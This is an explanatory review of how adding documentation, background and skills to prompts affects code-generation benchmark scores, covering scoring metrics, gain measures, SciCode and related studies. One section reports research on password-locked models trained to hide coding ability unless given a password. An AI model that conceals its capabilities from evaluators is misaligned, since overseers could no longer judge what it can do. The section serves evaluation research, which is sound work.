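# Adding domain knowledge to the prompt when measuring code-generation models: methods, size of the gains, and what the scores mean

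## What is added to the prompt and how generated code is scored

A code-generation model is a language model that writes program code from a description in ordinary language. The text it receives is called the prompt. To compare such models, researchers give each one the same benchmark, a fixed collection of programming tasks, and count how many it solves. Puzzles about lists and strings need little more than a task statement, but work in a specialised field often requires further knowledge, such as the names of a library's functions, the formula a meteorologist would use, or the conventions a project's maintainers expect in new code. A model may not have learned this in training, and whoever runs the test can supply it in the prompt.

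Domain material is text that supplies domain knowledge. A bare prompt contains only the task statement, and an augmented prompt adds domain material to it. Models often score higher with the augmented prompt, and research in this area mostly measures the difference.

### One task, five prompts

In meteorology, potential temperature is the temperature a parcel of air would reach if brought to a standard pressure without gaining or losing heat. Suppose a task asks for a Python function `theta(pressure_hpa, temp_k)` that takes a pressure in hectopascals and a temperature in kelvin and returns the potential temperature in kelvin. The function must use the earthkit-meteo library. The test calls `theta(800, 273)` and passes if the result is about 290.97.

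A model that knows the calculation from MetPy, another weather library, can easily make mistakes when calling the earthkit-meteo version. The MetPy function, documented in Unidata's *potential_temperature*, takes pressure first and temperature second, both with units. The earthkit-meteo function, documented in *earthkit.meteo.thermo.array.potential_temperature*, has the same name but takes temperature first and expects plain numbers in kelvin and pascals. The table shows the bare prompt and four ways to augment it. The signature and formula come from the earthkit-meteo page, while the usage example and the convention are illustrations.

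| Prompt | Text |
|---|---|
| Bare | Write `theta(pressure_hpa, temp_k)`, which returns the potential temperature in kelvin. Use earthkit-meteo. |
| With signature and description | The same, plus: `earthkit.meteo.thermo.array.potential_temperature(t, p)` computes the potential temperature from temperature `t` (K) and pressure `p` (Pa). |
| With a usage example | The same task, plus: `potential_temperature(300.0, 90000.0)  # about 309.2` |
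| With domain background | The same task, plus: θ = t (10⁵/p)^κ, where κ = R_d/c_pd, the gas constant of dry air divided by its specific heat. |
| With a framework convention | The same task, plus: functions in the array module take plain numbers or arrays in SI units; do not attach unit objects. |

The correct call is `potential_temperature(temp_k, pressure_hpa * 100)`. If the model keeps MetPy's argument order but converts the pressure correctly, the program runs without an error and returns more than 430,000 kelvin. If it gets the order right but leaves the pressure in hectopascals, the result is about 1,080 kelvin. The signature with its description gives both the order and the unit. The usage example shows the order, but the model has to infer the unit from the size of the number 90000. The convention gives only the units. With the formula, a model can compute the answer without calling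 the library, and a test that checks only the number would pass that code.

Published studies use the same kinds of material under different names. *When LLMs Meet API Documentation* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) divides the documentation of an API (the functions a library offers to other programs) into a description with the signature, a parameter list and example code. One of its tasks gives the model two arrays from the machine-learning library Ivy and the expected output, `ivy.array([5, 7, 9])`, and asks for the missing call. *On Mitigating Code LLM Hallucinations with API Documentation* (2024) uses a finer scale, from the API's name alone, through its description and its specification, to the full documentation. *Top General Performance = Top Domain Performance?* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) adds two kinds from the project itself, code that the new function depends on and existing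 code that resembles it. *SciCode* (Tian, Gao and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of research-level scientific programming, uses background text in which scientists explain the theory behind each step.

### Retrieval, coding agents and harnesses

Someone who knows the task can choose the material by hand. The alternative is retrieval, in which a search program scores every document in a collection for similarity to the task and gives the model the top few along with the task. *DocPrompting* (Zhou, Alon and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a request to generate HTML with Python syntax highlighting. The search returns three entries from the documentation of the library Pygments, one on the library itself and two on the classes needed, and the model writes code that uses both classes. The search can compare shared words, as the common method BM25 does, or numerical representations of meaning.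 Both kinds of search can miss the right page or return a wrong one, so scores with retrieved material depend on the search as well as the model. Hand-picked material removes that source of error and gives an upper limit on what retrieval can achieve.

Both arrangements assume that the model reads one prompt and answers once. A coding agent works over many steps, in which it reads files, runs commands, looks at the results and edits its code. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, points out that an agent changes its surroundings as it works, so early mistakes can spread and compound. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the program around the model, called the harness, as the layer that offers the model tools, manages its files, runs its scripts and returns the results. The harness also controls what enters the prompt. It may load a repository instruction file,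 which describes a project's conventions for agents, or offer a skill, a folder of written procedures that the agent opens when it judges it relevant. The person running the test therefore only partly controls which domain material the model has read before it writes its code.

### Scoring by running the code

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) set the pattern for most later work. Its HumanEval benchmark consists of 164 handwritten Python problems with an average of 7.7 tests each. A solution counts as correct if it passes all the tests for its problem, whatever approach it takes.

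Models usually draw their answers partly at random, so one model can solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. The pass rate, or pass@1, is the share of tasks solved at the first attempt. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. One could generate exactly k answers per task and check whether any passes, but that estimate varies a good deal from run to run. Chen and colleagues instead generate a larger number n, count the c correct ones, and ask how often a random choice of k from the n would contain at least one of them:

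$$\text{pass@}k = \text{average over tasks of}\; \left[\,1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\,\right]$$

The fraction is the chance that all k chosen answers are wrong. It equals the number of ways to choose k wrong answers divided by the number of ways to choose any k answers. With ten answers, three of them correct, pass@1 is 3/10 and pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or 91.7%. The shortcut 1 − (1 − 0.3)⁵ gives 83.2%, but it is biased and tends to be too low.

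Scores depend heavily on k, the number of attempts allowed per problem. The 2021 model Codex solved 28.8% of HumanEval with one attempt per problem and 70.2% with a hundred. *CONCUR* (Huang, Mahmud and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models on 115 tasks in concurrent Java, where several threads of a program run at once. GPT-5 solved 77.4% of the tasks with one attempt and 91.3% with three, while the small model codeqwen:7b rose from 21.7% to 47.0%. A high pass@k can overstate how useful a model is, because the user still has to recognise the right answer among the k attempts. For a user who has no tests, pass@1 is the more relevant score.

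Running code is strong evidence of whether it works, but the check can accept faulty programs or reject correct ones. Huang and colleagues used a model checker, a program that explores the possible orders in which threads can run, then read 115 of the accepted programs by hand and found nine faulty. In SciCode, the rejection of correct programs was a far bigger problem. Hu, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *SciCode-Verified*, audited its test problems and found 192 defects that made the tests reject correct solutions. Many were conventions that the tests enforced but the task statement omitted. For example, one matrix calculation has two equally valid choices of sign, but the tests accepted only one. Such a task is underspecified, because expertise would not tell a solver which choice to make. After the corrections, GPT-5.5 solved 90.6% of the main problems, up from 20.3%, with the scientists'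 background in the prompt both times. Some of the corrections added sentences to the task statement, so wording accounts for part of this rise.

### Why resemblance to a reference solution is weaker evidence

Before models could reliably write code that ran, researchers mostly compared their output with a reference solution. The simplest such score, BLEU, comes from machine translation and counts shared runs of words. Ren, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *CodeBLEU*, adapted it to programs as a weighted sum of four parts:

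$$\text{CodeBLEU} = \alpha\,\text{BLEU} + \beta\,\text{BLEU}_{\text{weight}} + \gamma\,\text{Match}_{\text{ast}} + \delta\,\text{Match}_{\text{df}}$$

The second part is a word match that gives the language's keywords five times the weight of other words. The third compares the grammatical structure of the two programs, and the fourth compares how values pass from one variable to another.

In one toy example from the same paper, the candidate differs from the reference only in the name of a local variable, so it is correct. Its four component scores are 75.71, 76.46, 100 and 100, which give 88.04 with equal weights. In another, the candidate lacks a closing brace and uses a variable before declaring it, so it would not compile, but it still scores 69.73. A score of 75 could therefore come from a working program written in another style or from a near copy that does not run.

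Chen and colleagues plotted the BLEU scores of Codex's right and wrong HumanEval answers, and the two distributions overlapped heavily. Similarity scores can also rank whole models in the wrong order. *CONCUR* computed CodeBLEU from its structure and data-flow parts alone, and zephyr:7b averaged 0.53 while wizardcoder:33b averaged 0.46, even though zephyr solved only 3.5% of the tasks and wizardcoder solved 41.7%.

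CodeBLEU remains in use because it takes less work than running the generated code. Zheng and colleagues used it because they judged it impractical to set up and run all 2,400 of their tasks, which span 15 programming languages. They concede that the metric does not fully capture whether code executes or passes tests. CodeBLEU rewards resemblance to a reference solution, so a prompt that contains similar code from the same project can raise the score by supplying matching names and phrasing, even if the program still fails. Their finding that domain knowledge improves performance by about 38% therefore refers to CodeBLEU scores, not to the number of working programs.

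### Three ways to state a gain

It also matters what the 38% is a percentage of, because three measures are in use. The gain is the pass rate with the augmented prompt minus the pass rate with the bare prompt, in percentage points. The relative gain divides the gain by the bare prompt's pass rate. The normalised gain, which Li and colleagues take from Hake (1998), divides the gain by the share of tasks that the bare prompt left unsolved.

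If one model goes from 20% to 30% and another goes from 60% to 70%, both gain 10 points. The relative gains are 50% and 17%, which makes the material look far more useful to the first model. Normalised gain divides the 10 points by the difference between the starting score and 100%, which gives 12.5% for the first model and 25% for the second, reversing the order.

*SkillsBench* ran 87 tasks with and without skills on 18 combinations of model and harness, and each measure ranks a different combination first. The relative gains below are calculated from the published pass rates.

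| Harness and model | Bare | With skills | Gain (points) | Relative gain | Normalised gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands, GLM 5.1 | 32.7% | 58.4% | **25.7** | 79% | 38.1% |
| OpenHands, MiniMax M2.7 | 18.1% | 34.9% | 16.8 | **93%** | 20.5% |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 60.8% | 24.8 | 69% | **38.7%** |

Relative gains can mislead most when the baseline score is low. Zhou and colleagues report that retrieved documentation raised the pass@1 of the model CodeT5 by 2.85 points, a relative gain of 52%. Both figures are correct, and together they imply a pass rate of about 5.5% without documentation and a normalised gain of about 3%. On the 100 tasks that had tests, the improvement amounts to roughly three more solved. The 38% gain that Zheng and colleagues report is also relative. Averaged over their models, it corresponds to about 15 points on CodeBLEU's 100-point scale. Readers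 can calculate the absolute, relative and normalised gains from the two pass rates, but they cannot recover either pass rate from a relative gain alone.

### One model, several scores

On the corrected SciCode problems, GPT-5.5 solves 90.6% of main problems when the prompt includes the scientists' background and 65.6% when it does not. It solves 95.1% of subproblems, the smaller steps that make up each main problem, with the background and 82.6% without it. In *SkillsBench*, the same model scores 67.3% with skills and 51.5% without them in the OpenHands harness, and 66.5% with skills and 46.8% without them in Codex, OpenAI's own harness.

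Tian and colleagues recognized early on that a SciCode score without background reflects scientific knowledge and reasoning as well as coding, while adding background shifts the emphasis to coding and following instructions. They made the setting without background their standard. The best model of 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved 4.6% of main problems in that setting and 12.3% with background. Hu and colleagues included background in their main comparison of twelve models. The gap between the 4.6% from 2024 and the 90.6% from 2026 therefore reflects differences in model, test version and prompt, and the two numbers don't show how much each contributed.

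The right figure to quote depends on the reader's purpose. An evaluator interested in elicitation, which means getting the best performance out of a model, has reason to prefer the higher one. The 65.6% is more useful to a scientist who will type a short request and expect the model to know the physics.

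## Deciding what the score should measure

Domain material can raise a pass rate by bringing out knowledge that the model has but did not use, supplying knowledge that it lacks, or stating a requirement that the task statement left out. An evaluator cannot tell from the pass rate alone which of these happened. Only the first is elicitation in the strict sense, so the evaluator should decide before writing the prompt which gains to count.

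### Three reasons for a gain

In the potential-temperature task, a single line of documentation could work in all three ways. The line might say that the earthkit-meteo function takes temperature first, pressure second, and uses SI units throughout. A model trained on the library may still write the arguments in MetPy's order, which the line would correct, while a model that had never seen the library would learn the order from it. If the task's author forgot to mention kelvin, a model that returns 17.82 degrees Celsius has the physics right but fails the test, and the words "SI units" would be enough to make it pass. The reason for a gain therefore depends on the model and the task as well as the text.

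Hu and colleagues studied GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.8 on 31 SciCode subproblems. At least two of the three models failed each subproblem without the background written by scientists and solved it with the background. The researchers compared the two programs each model wrote, reproduced the computations and traced the failures to the step where they began.

Some of these failures involved knowledge that the models had but did not use. One problem concerns the finite-element method, which solves equations over a region by dividing it into small pieces. It specifies an unusual form of the equations, and all three models silently replaced it with the textbook form. The background only repeated the prompt's equations at the point where the models had to implement them, and the models then kept to them. In another problem, a simulation at constant temperature, the models chose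 the correct numerical scheme but made bookkeeping errors, such as halving a half-step twice. The background served as a check on the implementation in that case.

Other failures came from a missing fact. In a problem about light scattering from a layered electron gas, the models used the wrong momentum transfer for light that bounces straight back. The background gave the correct value, which is twice the photon's momentum.

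A problem about nanoparticles held in place by light is harder to classify. The background derives the system's Hamiltonian, the expression for its energy, in several steps from the forces between the particles. Without this background, Claude Opus 4.8 left out the stiffness of the optical trap, GPT-5.5 left out a shift in frequency, and Gemini 3.5 Flash doubled the stiffness. A model may know everything the derivation requires and still not combine it reliably. Repeated attempts would help to classify the failure, because a model that sometimes derives the right expression unaided probably has the necessary knowledge.

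Hu and colleagues describe the failures as knowledge gaps rather than noise. They point out that two weaker DeepSeek models lose more without the background than the three stronger models do. The description of failures as knowledge gaps fits the scattering problem, but not the finite-element problem, where the prompt already contained everything the models needed.

Of the 262 defects that the same audit corrected in the original benchmark, 77 were conventions that the tasks left unstated, such as the choice of sign in the matrix calculation. Stating the convention lets a correct program pass but doesn't teach the model any linear algebra, so it belongs in the task statement, where every model receives it both with and without the domain material. If it appears only in the domain material, part of the gain comes from repairing the task.

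### SciCode with and without background

SciCode was an early attempt to make the choice explicit, since evaluators can switch the scientists' background on or off. They can also choose whether the model builds on correct reference code for earlier steps or on its own previous answers, including any errors. In the standard setting, the model received no background and built on its own code, because Tian and colleagues considered this closest to how scientists would use a model. Even in this setting, the prompt included an instruction to recall useful knowledge, which is a mild form of general elicitation.

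In 2024, adding the background raised the share of subproblems that Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved from 26.0% to 35.4%, and the share that GPT-4o solved from 25.0% to 35.4%. Openly available models gained less, which Tian and colleagues suggested might reflect weaker instruction following. They took the gains as evidence that the models lacked scientific knowledge and reasoning. But the problems still had their defects then, and a background text that included a convention missing from the problem would also have raised the score.

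The corrected problems give cleaner evidence because the task statement now includes the missing requirements. Hu and colleagues tested five models both ways. The table shows their pass rates and the gains calculated from them.

| Model | Subproblems without background | With background | Gain (points) | Main problems without background | With background | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
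| GPT-5.5 | 82.6% | 95.1% | 12.5 | 65.6% | 90.6% | 25.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 80.5% | 97.2% | 16.7 | 51.6% | 87.5% | 35.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 81.9% | 92.3% | 10.4 | 57.8% | 78.1% | 20.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview | 68.1% | 90.2% | 22.1 | 46.4% | 78.1% | 31.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview | 62.8% | 83.7% | 20.9 | 40.6% | 68.8% | 28.2 |

The gains on main problems are larger because a main problem counts as solved only if all its subproblems pass. One missing fact can make the whole problem fail. Most of these scores come from single runs, so small differences between models mean little.

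With background in the prompt, GPT-5.6 Sol solves 98.3% of corrected subproblems and 92.2% of main problems on SciCode, which is close to the benchmark's ceiling. Evaluators now have more room to separate strong models if they leave the background out, which makes scientific knowledge part of the test.

The usually quoted SciCode figures are lower because they come from the original problems. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, takes its figures from the testing company Artificial Analysis, which publishes only one subproblem score per model, so the figures cannot show how much performance depends on background. On 21 July 2026, the scores were 60% for Claude Fable 5, 59% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K3, and 56% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

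### Where elicitation ends

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) defines a model as having a capability if it performs the task well under some reasonable prompt. A prompt is reasonable if it does not itself provide the capability. This definition helps separate elicitation from teaching. In the paper's example, which is translating single words from French to English, an evaluator may ask the model to imitate a professional translator but may not include a French–English dictionary in the prompt.

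API documentation looks much like the dictionary. Whether it disqualifies the prompt depends on which capability the evaluator has named. A prompt with a function's signature supplies the knowledge being tested if the claim is that a model knows earthkit-meteo, but the signature is part of the task if the claim is that the model can write correct weather software from documentation. The evaluator therefore has to settle the wording of the claim before judging whether the prompt is fair.

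METR (2024), an independent evaluator of AI models, makes a related distinction in its elicitation guidelines, which classify failures by how the evaluator should respond. METR calls a failure "spurious" if the model lacked a few facts that would help on every task, such as the current date or how its tools work. The evaluator can put these facts in every prompt. Failures caused by a lack of domain knowledge, or of a hint that only one task needs, are "real". The evaluator may try to reduce them on practice tasks but must leave any that remain on the test tasks in the score. An ambiguous instruction is a bug in the task, so the evaluator fixes it and reruns the task, or counts a reasonable interpretation as a success.

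These rules leave a hard case for anyone testing a single library, because the library's manual might help on every task in the benchmark and on almost no task outside it. METR requires the fix for a spurious failure to work across nearly all kinds of tasks, so a failure caused by not knowing the library would count as real. METR describes the guidelines as informed guesses and had not yet tested whether the categories behave as expected.

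Other evaluators use the word elicitation more broadly. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* covers methods that "unlock or enhance" a model's abilities after training, including internet access. A model with internet access can look up a function it has never encountered. Its elicited performance then includes knowledge it found during the test, so readers need to know which tools the model had.

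### PartialOrderEval: from a bare signature to a worked method

Models do worse on specialised programming benchmarks than on general ones, either because they lack domain knowledge or because the prompts give too little detail. In *More Than a Score*, Zi, Menon and Guha (2025) tried to find out which by varying how much detail the prompts give. Their method, PartialOrderEval, turns each benchmark problem into 41 prompts, ranging from almost no description to a full account of the solution.

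They applied it to HumanEval and to two parts of ParEval, a benchmark of scientific and parallel programming in C++. Each part has 60 problems on topics such as Fourier transforms and graph operations. One part asks for ordinary serial programs, and the other asks for programs that use OpenMP, a standard interface for splitting work among processors that share memory.

Zi and colleagues created the most detailed prompt for each problem first. They gave GPT-4.1 the original prompt and the reference solution and had it describe the solution step by step. They made sure that the description never contained the complete code and that Qwen2.5-Coder-14B could pass at least 80% of the time with it. To reach that threshold, they edited or regenerated the prompts for 6 serial and 19 OpenMP problems.

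They then removed detail in three ways. A small model summarised each description at seven lengths between 10 and 200 words. A second method kept a random 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of the paragraphs, and a third cut a continuous block of sentences covering one of the same four shares. Each deletion method produced four versions at every level, so the two methods together produced 32 prompts. The last prompt had no description, only the function's signature and any necessary imports or helper code. The order is partial because some pairs can't be ranked, such as two prompts that keep different paragraphs in the same proportion.

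The test covered four sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder, from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, and four Llama 3 models, from 1 to 70 billion. Each model generated one answer per prompt, without random sampling. The table shows pass rates for the largest Qwen model.

| Prompt | HumanEval | ParEval serial | ParEval OpenMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature only | 28.0% | – | 48.3% |
| Summary | 92.1% (200 words) | 90.0% (150 words) | 80.0% (200 words) |
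| Fullest description | 86.0% | 98.3% | 96.7% |
| Benchmark's original prompt | 86.6% | 80.0% | 66.7% |

On HumanEval, scores rise steeply as the summary gets longer and then flatten. The model reaches 79.9% with a 50-word summary and 86.0% with 100 words. It peaks at 200 words and loses six points with the full description, so extra detail can lower the score. On ParEval, scores climb more slowly, and no shorter prompt matches the fullest one. The Llama models followed the same broad pattern.

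Much of the rise from the signature-only prompt is weak evidence about the effect of domain knowledge. A function's name and argument types often do not determine what it should do, so the first few words of description mainly supply the requirement. The original prompt is a better baseline. The fullest description scores 30.0 points above it on OpenMP and 18.3 above it on the serial problems, but 0.6 below it on HumanEval, a difference of one problem.

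The 30-point gain is a generous upper limit. Zi and colleagues revised almost a third of the OpenMP prompts until Qwen2.5-Coder-14B could pass with them, then reported the same model's score on the same problems, which partly guaranteed a high result. The 200-word summaries raised the score by 13.3 points over the original prompt, but they also derive from text based on the solution.

One of the published examples shows how much the descriptions reveal. The original task asks for an inverse Fourier transform and provides a function for the forward transform. The full description explains the method: flip the sign of every imaginary part, run the forward transform, flip the signs again, and divide by the number of elements. Even the ten-word summary identifies the method. A model still has to write the C++, but it no longer has to find the method. Including either description in the prompt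 is therefore answer leakage if the score is meant to include finding the method.

Even with a detailed prompt, the remaining work is hard for small models. When the prompt kept 80% of the paragraphs, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 76.7% of OpenMP problems and the 1.5-billion-parameter one solved 42.9%. That gap is 33.8 points, compared with 16 on HumanEval. A detailed prompt thus removes the need for part of the ability being tested, but the model must still turn a description into working code.

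Zi and colleagues also asked which details matter. They used Claude Sonnet 4 to label the contents of the prompts at each length, with categories that OpenAI's o3 had drafted. Nearly every prompt included the goal, even at ten words. Longer prompts more often included inputs and outputs, edge cases such as empty lists, the core behaviour and a step-by-step breakdown of the solution. Mentions of a general algorithm or data structure increased less.

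The paper's abstract calls input and output specifications, edge cases and stepwise breakdowns the key drivers of the improvement. The evidence does not fully support this, because longer summaries contain more of many kinds of detail, so the rise in scores cannot be attributed to any one of them. Isolating a cause would require removing one kind of detail while keeping the others, which Zi and colleagues propose as future work. The list is still useful for checking a prompt. Specifications and edge cases often state requirements that belong in the task statement, whereas a stepwise breakdown supplies a method or cues one the model has already learned. The fullest prompts contain both, so the experiment cannot show whether the models lacked knowledge or lacked instructions.

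### Stating ability relative to resources

An evaluator can avoid this problem by including the material in the claim, reporting that a model solves a class of tasks when given documentation Y. The claim then holds whether the documentation reminded the model of something or taught it something new. It also matches how people use these systems, since what users get depends on what they can provide. The AI Security Institute reasons similarly about misuse, relating a model's capabilities to the skills, knowledge and resources of different malicious actors, who differ in their ability to write prompts, judge the output and pay for computing.

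The objection to including domain knowledge in the prompt is that the score then depends partly on who wrote it. In PartialOrderEval, GPT-4.1 and three researchers helped prepare the added text behind the 96.7% score, and they could see the reference solution. In SciCode, scientists wrote the background specifically for each problem. Another team with a less skilled writer could report a lower score for the same model, and a reader who saw only the two scores would attribute the difference to the model.

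Defenders of the practice can answer that human programmers also use documentation, and that looking up the order of two arguments doesn't make a meteorologist a poor programmer. METR considers a task faulty in the reverse case, when the people who took the test relied on information that the model could not reach, because the comparison is then unfair to the model.

That answer works well for a library's manual, which exists independently of the task, but not for a text that someone prepared from the solution. A programmer who was given the steps of the inverse Fourier transform would get credit for the code but not for the method, and a model should be scored the same way. The comparison also assumes that the programmer found the right page, whereas with hand-picked material someone has already found it for the model.

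Even without documentation, a score still depends on how the author worded the prompt. Summaries of 50 to 100 words already beat ParEval's original prompts, for example. Every pass rate depends on conditions like these, and a claim of the form "given Y" at least makes them visible. To judge such a claim, a reader needs to know what Y contains, who wrote it, and whether they had seen the solution or the tests.

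### When prompting changes nothing

A gain shows that the augmented prompt helped. The absence of a gain is harder to interpret, because the model may have an ability that no prompt tried so far has brought out. To study this, Greenblatt and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter coding model to write good programs only when the prompt contained a password, and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to recover the hidden ability without the password.

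On tasks that need long answers, such as writing code, fine-tuning the model (training it further) on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations. Reinforcement learning, in which the model tries answers and learns from their scores, also recovered much of the ability in many cases.

*The Elicitation Game* compared fine-tuning with prompting on password-locked models and on a new type designed to resist elicitation. Prompting recovered the ability of both types on multiple-choice questions, but on a code-generation task only fine-tuning recovered the new type's ability. An evaluator who relied on prompting alone would have wrongly concluded that the new models could not write the code.

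The researchers deliberately hid the ability in these models. Greenblatt and colleagues note that only a few natural cases of failed elicitation are known, so the experiments show that prompting can fail to reveal an ability, but not how often this happens. Fine-tuning is also hard to interpret in an ordinary model, because the training may teach the skill instead of uncovering it. If adding a domain manual to the prompt leaves the pass rate unchanged, that text did not help in that prompt, but the model may still be capable of the task.

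### Choosing the prompt for the purpose

Recent guidance recommends deciding the purpose of a test before anything else. The draft that the US standards institute announced in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) begins with defining objectives. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), a document from nine countries and the European Union, builds on that draft. It recommends that evaluators establish why they are testing, define precisely what they want to measure, and check that the test measures it. If the quantity has several components, they should measure each separately or keep them from distorting the result. Specialised programming combines domain knowledge with coding skill, so this advice favours running both the bare and the augmented prompt.

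#### Estimating the most a model could do

In a risk assessment, underestimating the model is the more serious error. The AI Security Institute reports research in which elicitation improved performance by the same amount as using five to twenty times more training compute would have. The prompt should therefore include whatever a capable, determined user could plausibly obtain, which may well include manuals and expert advice. METR wants evaluators to use the best available version of the model and its tools, and to improve the setup on practice tasks before running the final test. It also wants them to declare at the end that they know of no easy way to improve the result dramatically.

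Working hard on a prompt risks fitting it to the test. The AI Security Institute's protocol calls for a suitable baseline, a pilot study and protection against leaked test data, and its researchers report both negative and positive results. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science suggests exploring with two to five tasks, tuning on 70–80% of the tasks and reserving 20–30% for the final score. The same rule applies to domain material, so someone who rewrites a manual after watching a model fail should measure the improvement on other tasks.

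The split leaves few problems for the final test when a benchmark is small. With 60 problems, as in each part of ParEval, the final set would contain 12 to 18, and a single problem would move the score by six to eight points. The network calls its percentages a rule of thumb and notes that the absolute number of tuning tasks matters more. METR suggests comparing scores on the practice and test tasks, since a much higher score on the practice tasks may mean that the prompt has become too specific.

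#### Comparing models

A comparison needs the same tasks and scoring for every model, but not always the same prompt. Under the network's guidance, scoring should always be comparable, while how far to standardise the prompt depends on the question. All models should receive the same pages in the same form if the question is which makes better use of a given manual, but the manual should be left out when comparing what they know about the domain.

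When the aim is to compare models at their best, each model can have its own prompt, because wording that helps one may hurt another. The evaluator should put similar effort into each prompt and record what was tried. Otherwise, the comparison may favor the model whose prompt received more work. Changing the prompt can also change how the models rank.

#### Forecasting use at work

A test meant to forecast performance in real use should use the prompt that people will actually use. The network advises evaluators to match the format, interaction style and difficulty of real work as closely as is practical. It also points out that elicitation does not always aim to find a model's upper limit. If a company's coding assistant searches internal documentation, the test should include that search and its mistakes. If employees will type two sentences and attach nothing, including a manual in the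 prompt would make the forecast too optimistic.

The meaning of a score also depends on the other test conditions. GPT-5.5 scored 65.6% on SciCode's main problems without background, but each step could call correct reference code for the steps before it. A scientist who supplies only the task has to build on the model's own earlier answers, so an error in the first step can spoil every later one. The 65.6% may therefore overstate how well the model would do for that scientist.

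## Checking what the model already knows

Documentation can raise a pass rate only on tasks that the model fails with the bare prompt, and only if it contains information the model lacked. A model has to guess the names in a library it has never seen, but if it has seen thousands of programs that use the library, it already calls most of the functions correctly, so even the right page adds little and a wrong one can do harm. Checking which case applies takes much less work than a full comparison of prompts with and without documentation.

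The most direct check is to run the bare prompt on a sample of tasks and read the failures. Some will be invalid calls, which name a function that doesn't exist or pass arguments the function doesn't accept. A script can count these by comparing each call with the library's function signatures. Many invalid calls suggest that the model doesn't know the library, but a low count is weaker evidence that it does. In the potential-temperature task, for example, the call with swapped arguments fits the signature but gives the wrong answer.

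An evaluator can also check without running the model, either by comparing the library's release date with the model's training cutoff (the date its training data ends) or by counting how often the library's functions appear in public code. Another option is to rename a familiar library so that the model's memory of the names is useless.

### Renaming Pandas

In *When Language Model Meets Private Library*, Zan, Chen and colleagues (2022) studied how models handle a company's internal libraries, which never appear in public code. They took 101 tasks for Pandas, a popular Python library for tables of data, and replaced every keyword related to it while keeping the problems the same. `pandas` became `monkey`, `dataframe` became `knowledgeframe`, and `isin`, which checks whether values are in a list, became `incontain`. Codex, with 12 billion parameters, solved 18.88% of the original tasks and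 1.47% of the renamed ones. CodeGen, with 350 million parameters, fell from 14.24% to 0.95%.

The fall shows how much the models relied on remembered names, but a score near zero was almost inevitable because even an expert Pandas programmer couldn't guess `incontain` from a bare prompt. The score with documentation is more informative. Zan and colleagues reworded the descriptions of the renamed functions and gave Codex the name, signature and a one-sentence description of every function in the reference solution. Codex still solved only 3.58% of the tasks, so missing names were not its only problem.

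Documentation helped Codex far more with TorchData, a real library so new that GitHub held no code using it. The pass rate on 50 tasks rose from 7.16% to 25.03%. The table shows the same experiment with CodeGen. The researchers also tested CodeGen with documentation for the original Pandas and NumPy, a library for numerical arrays.

| Library | Bare | With the functions in the reference solution | With the top two search results |
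|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 14.24% | 11.21% | 9.54% |
| Pandas, renamed | 0.95% | 2.14% | 2.46% |
| NumPy | 19.31% | 21.41% | 18.30% |
| NumPy, renamed | 5.15% | 9.47% | 6.65% |
| TorchData | 6.72% | 9.84% | 7.52% |

With search results in the prompt, CodeGen did worse on both familiar libraries and better on all three unfamiliar ones. Even giving it the right functions lowered its Pandas score by three points, perhaps partly because it had little training on prompts like these. Zan and colleagues trained a second version on code with function descriptions inserted, and giving that version the right functions raised its Pandas score from 13.58% to 19.96%. A model is therefore less likely to gain from added information about a library it already knows, but it still can.

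Renaming is still useful because it works on any library and keeps the existing tests. However, it only prevents the model from using the names it remembers. A strong model may recognise Pandas behind `monkey` and, once it has the new names, use what it remembers about how the library works.

### Common and rare functions

A model may know a library's well-known functions well and its obscure ones hardly at all. *On Mitigating Code LLM Hallucinations with API Documentation* measured this with CloudAPIBench, a set of 622 Python tasks that each require one call to a cloud service from Amazon or Microsoft. Each prompt contains the imports, the variables and a comment describing what the call should do, and stops just before the call.

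To estimate how often each function might have appeared in a model's training data, the researchers counted calls and definitions with its name in The Stack v2, a large public code collection used for training. They searched only files that import the provider's library or mention the provider in their path, which excludes many unrelated functions with the same name. Functions with up to 10 occurrences count as rare, 11 to 100 as medium and more than 100 as common. Each group includes functions with different numbers of required arguments, so that the rare functions are not simply the ones that are harder to call. They acknowledge that the counts are noisy.

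A call counts as valid if it uses the right function with arguments that fit the signature. GPT-4o made valid calls in 93.66% of tasks with common functions and 38.58% of tasks with rare functions. In the rare-function tasks, just over half of its invalid calls named a function that doesn't exist, and another third used the right function with the wrong arguments. GPT-4o scored 90.20% on HumanEval, so a high score there doesn't rule out poor knowledge of rare functions.

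The researchers then had the model draft a call, used the draft to search for one page of documentation, and gave the model that page for a second attempt. To study the effect of a weak search, they set it to return the right page exactly half the time. They also tried a selective version, which added a page only if the drafted function did not exist or the model had given part of its name a probability below 80%. The table shows GPT-4o's valid calls.

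| Functions | Bare | Page always added | Page added selectively | Tasks that received a page in the selective version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | 38.58% | 47.94% | 55.43% | 50.56% |
| Medium | 78.67% | 53.33% | 82.00% | 9.33% |
| Common | 93.66% | 54.63% | 94.15% | 3.41% |
| All | 66.40% | 51.45% | 74.60% | – |

Always adding a page raised GPT-4o's score by 9 points on rare functions but lowered it by 39 points on common ones, to 54.63%. By a rough calculation, if the model still succeeded about 94% of the time on common functions when given the right page, it must have succeeded only about 16% of the time when given a wrong one. It apparently followed the wrong page even for functions it could use correctly without one.

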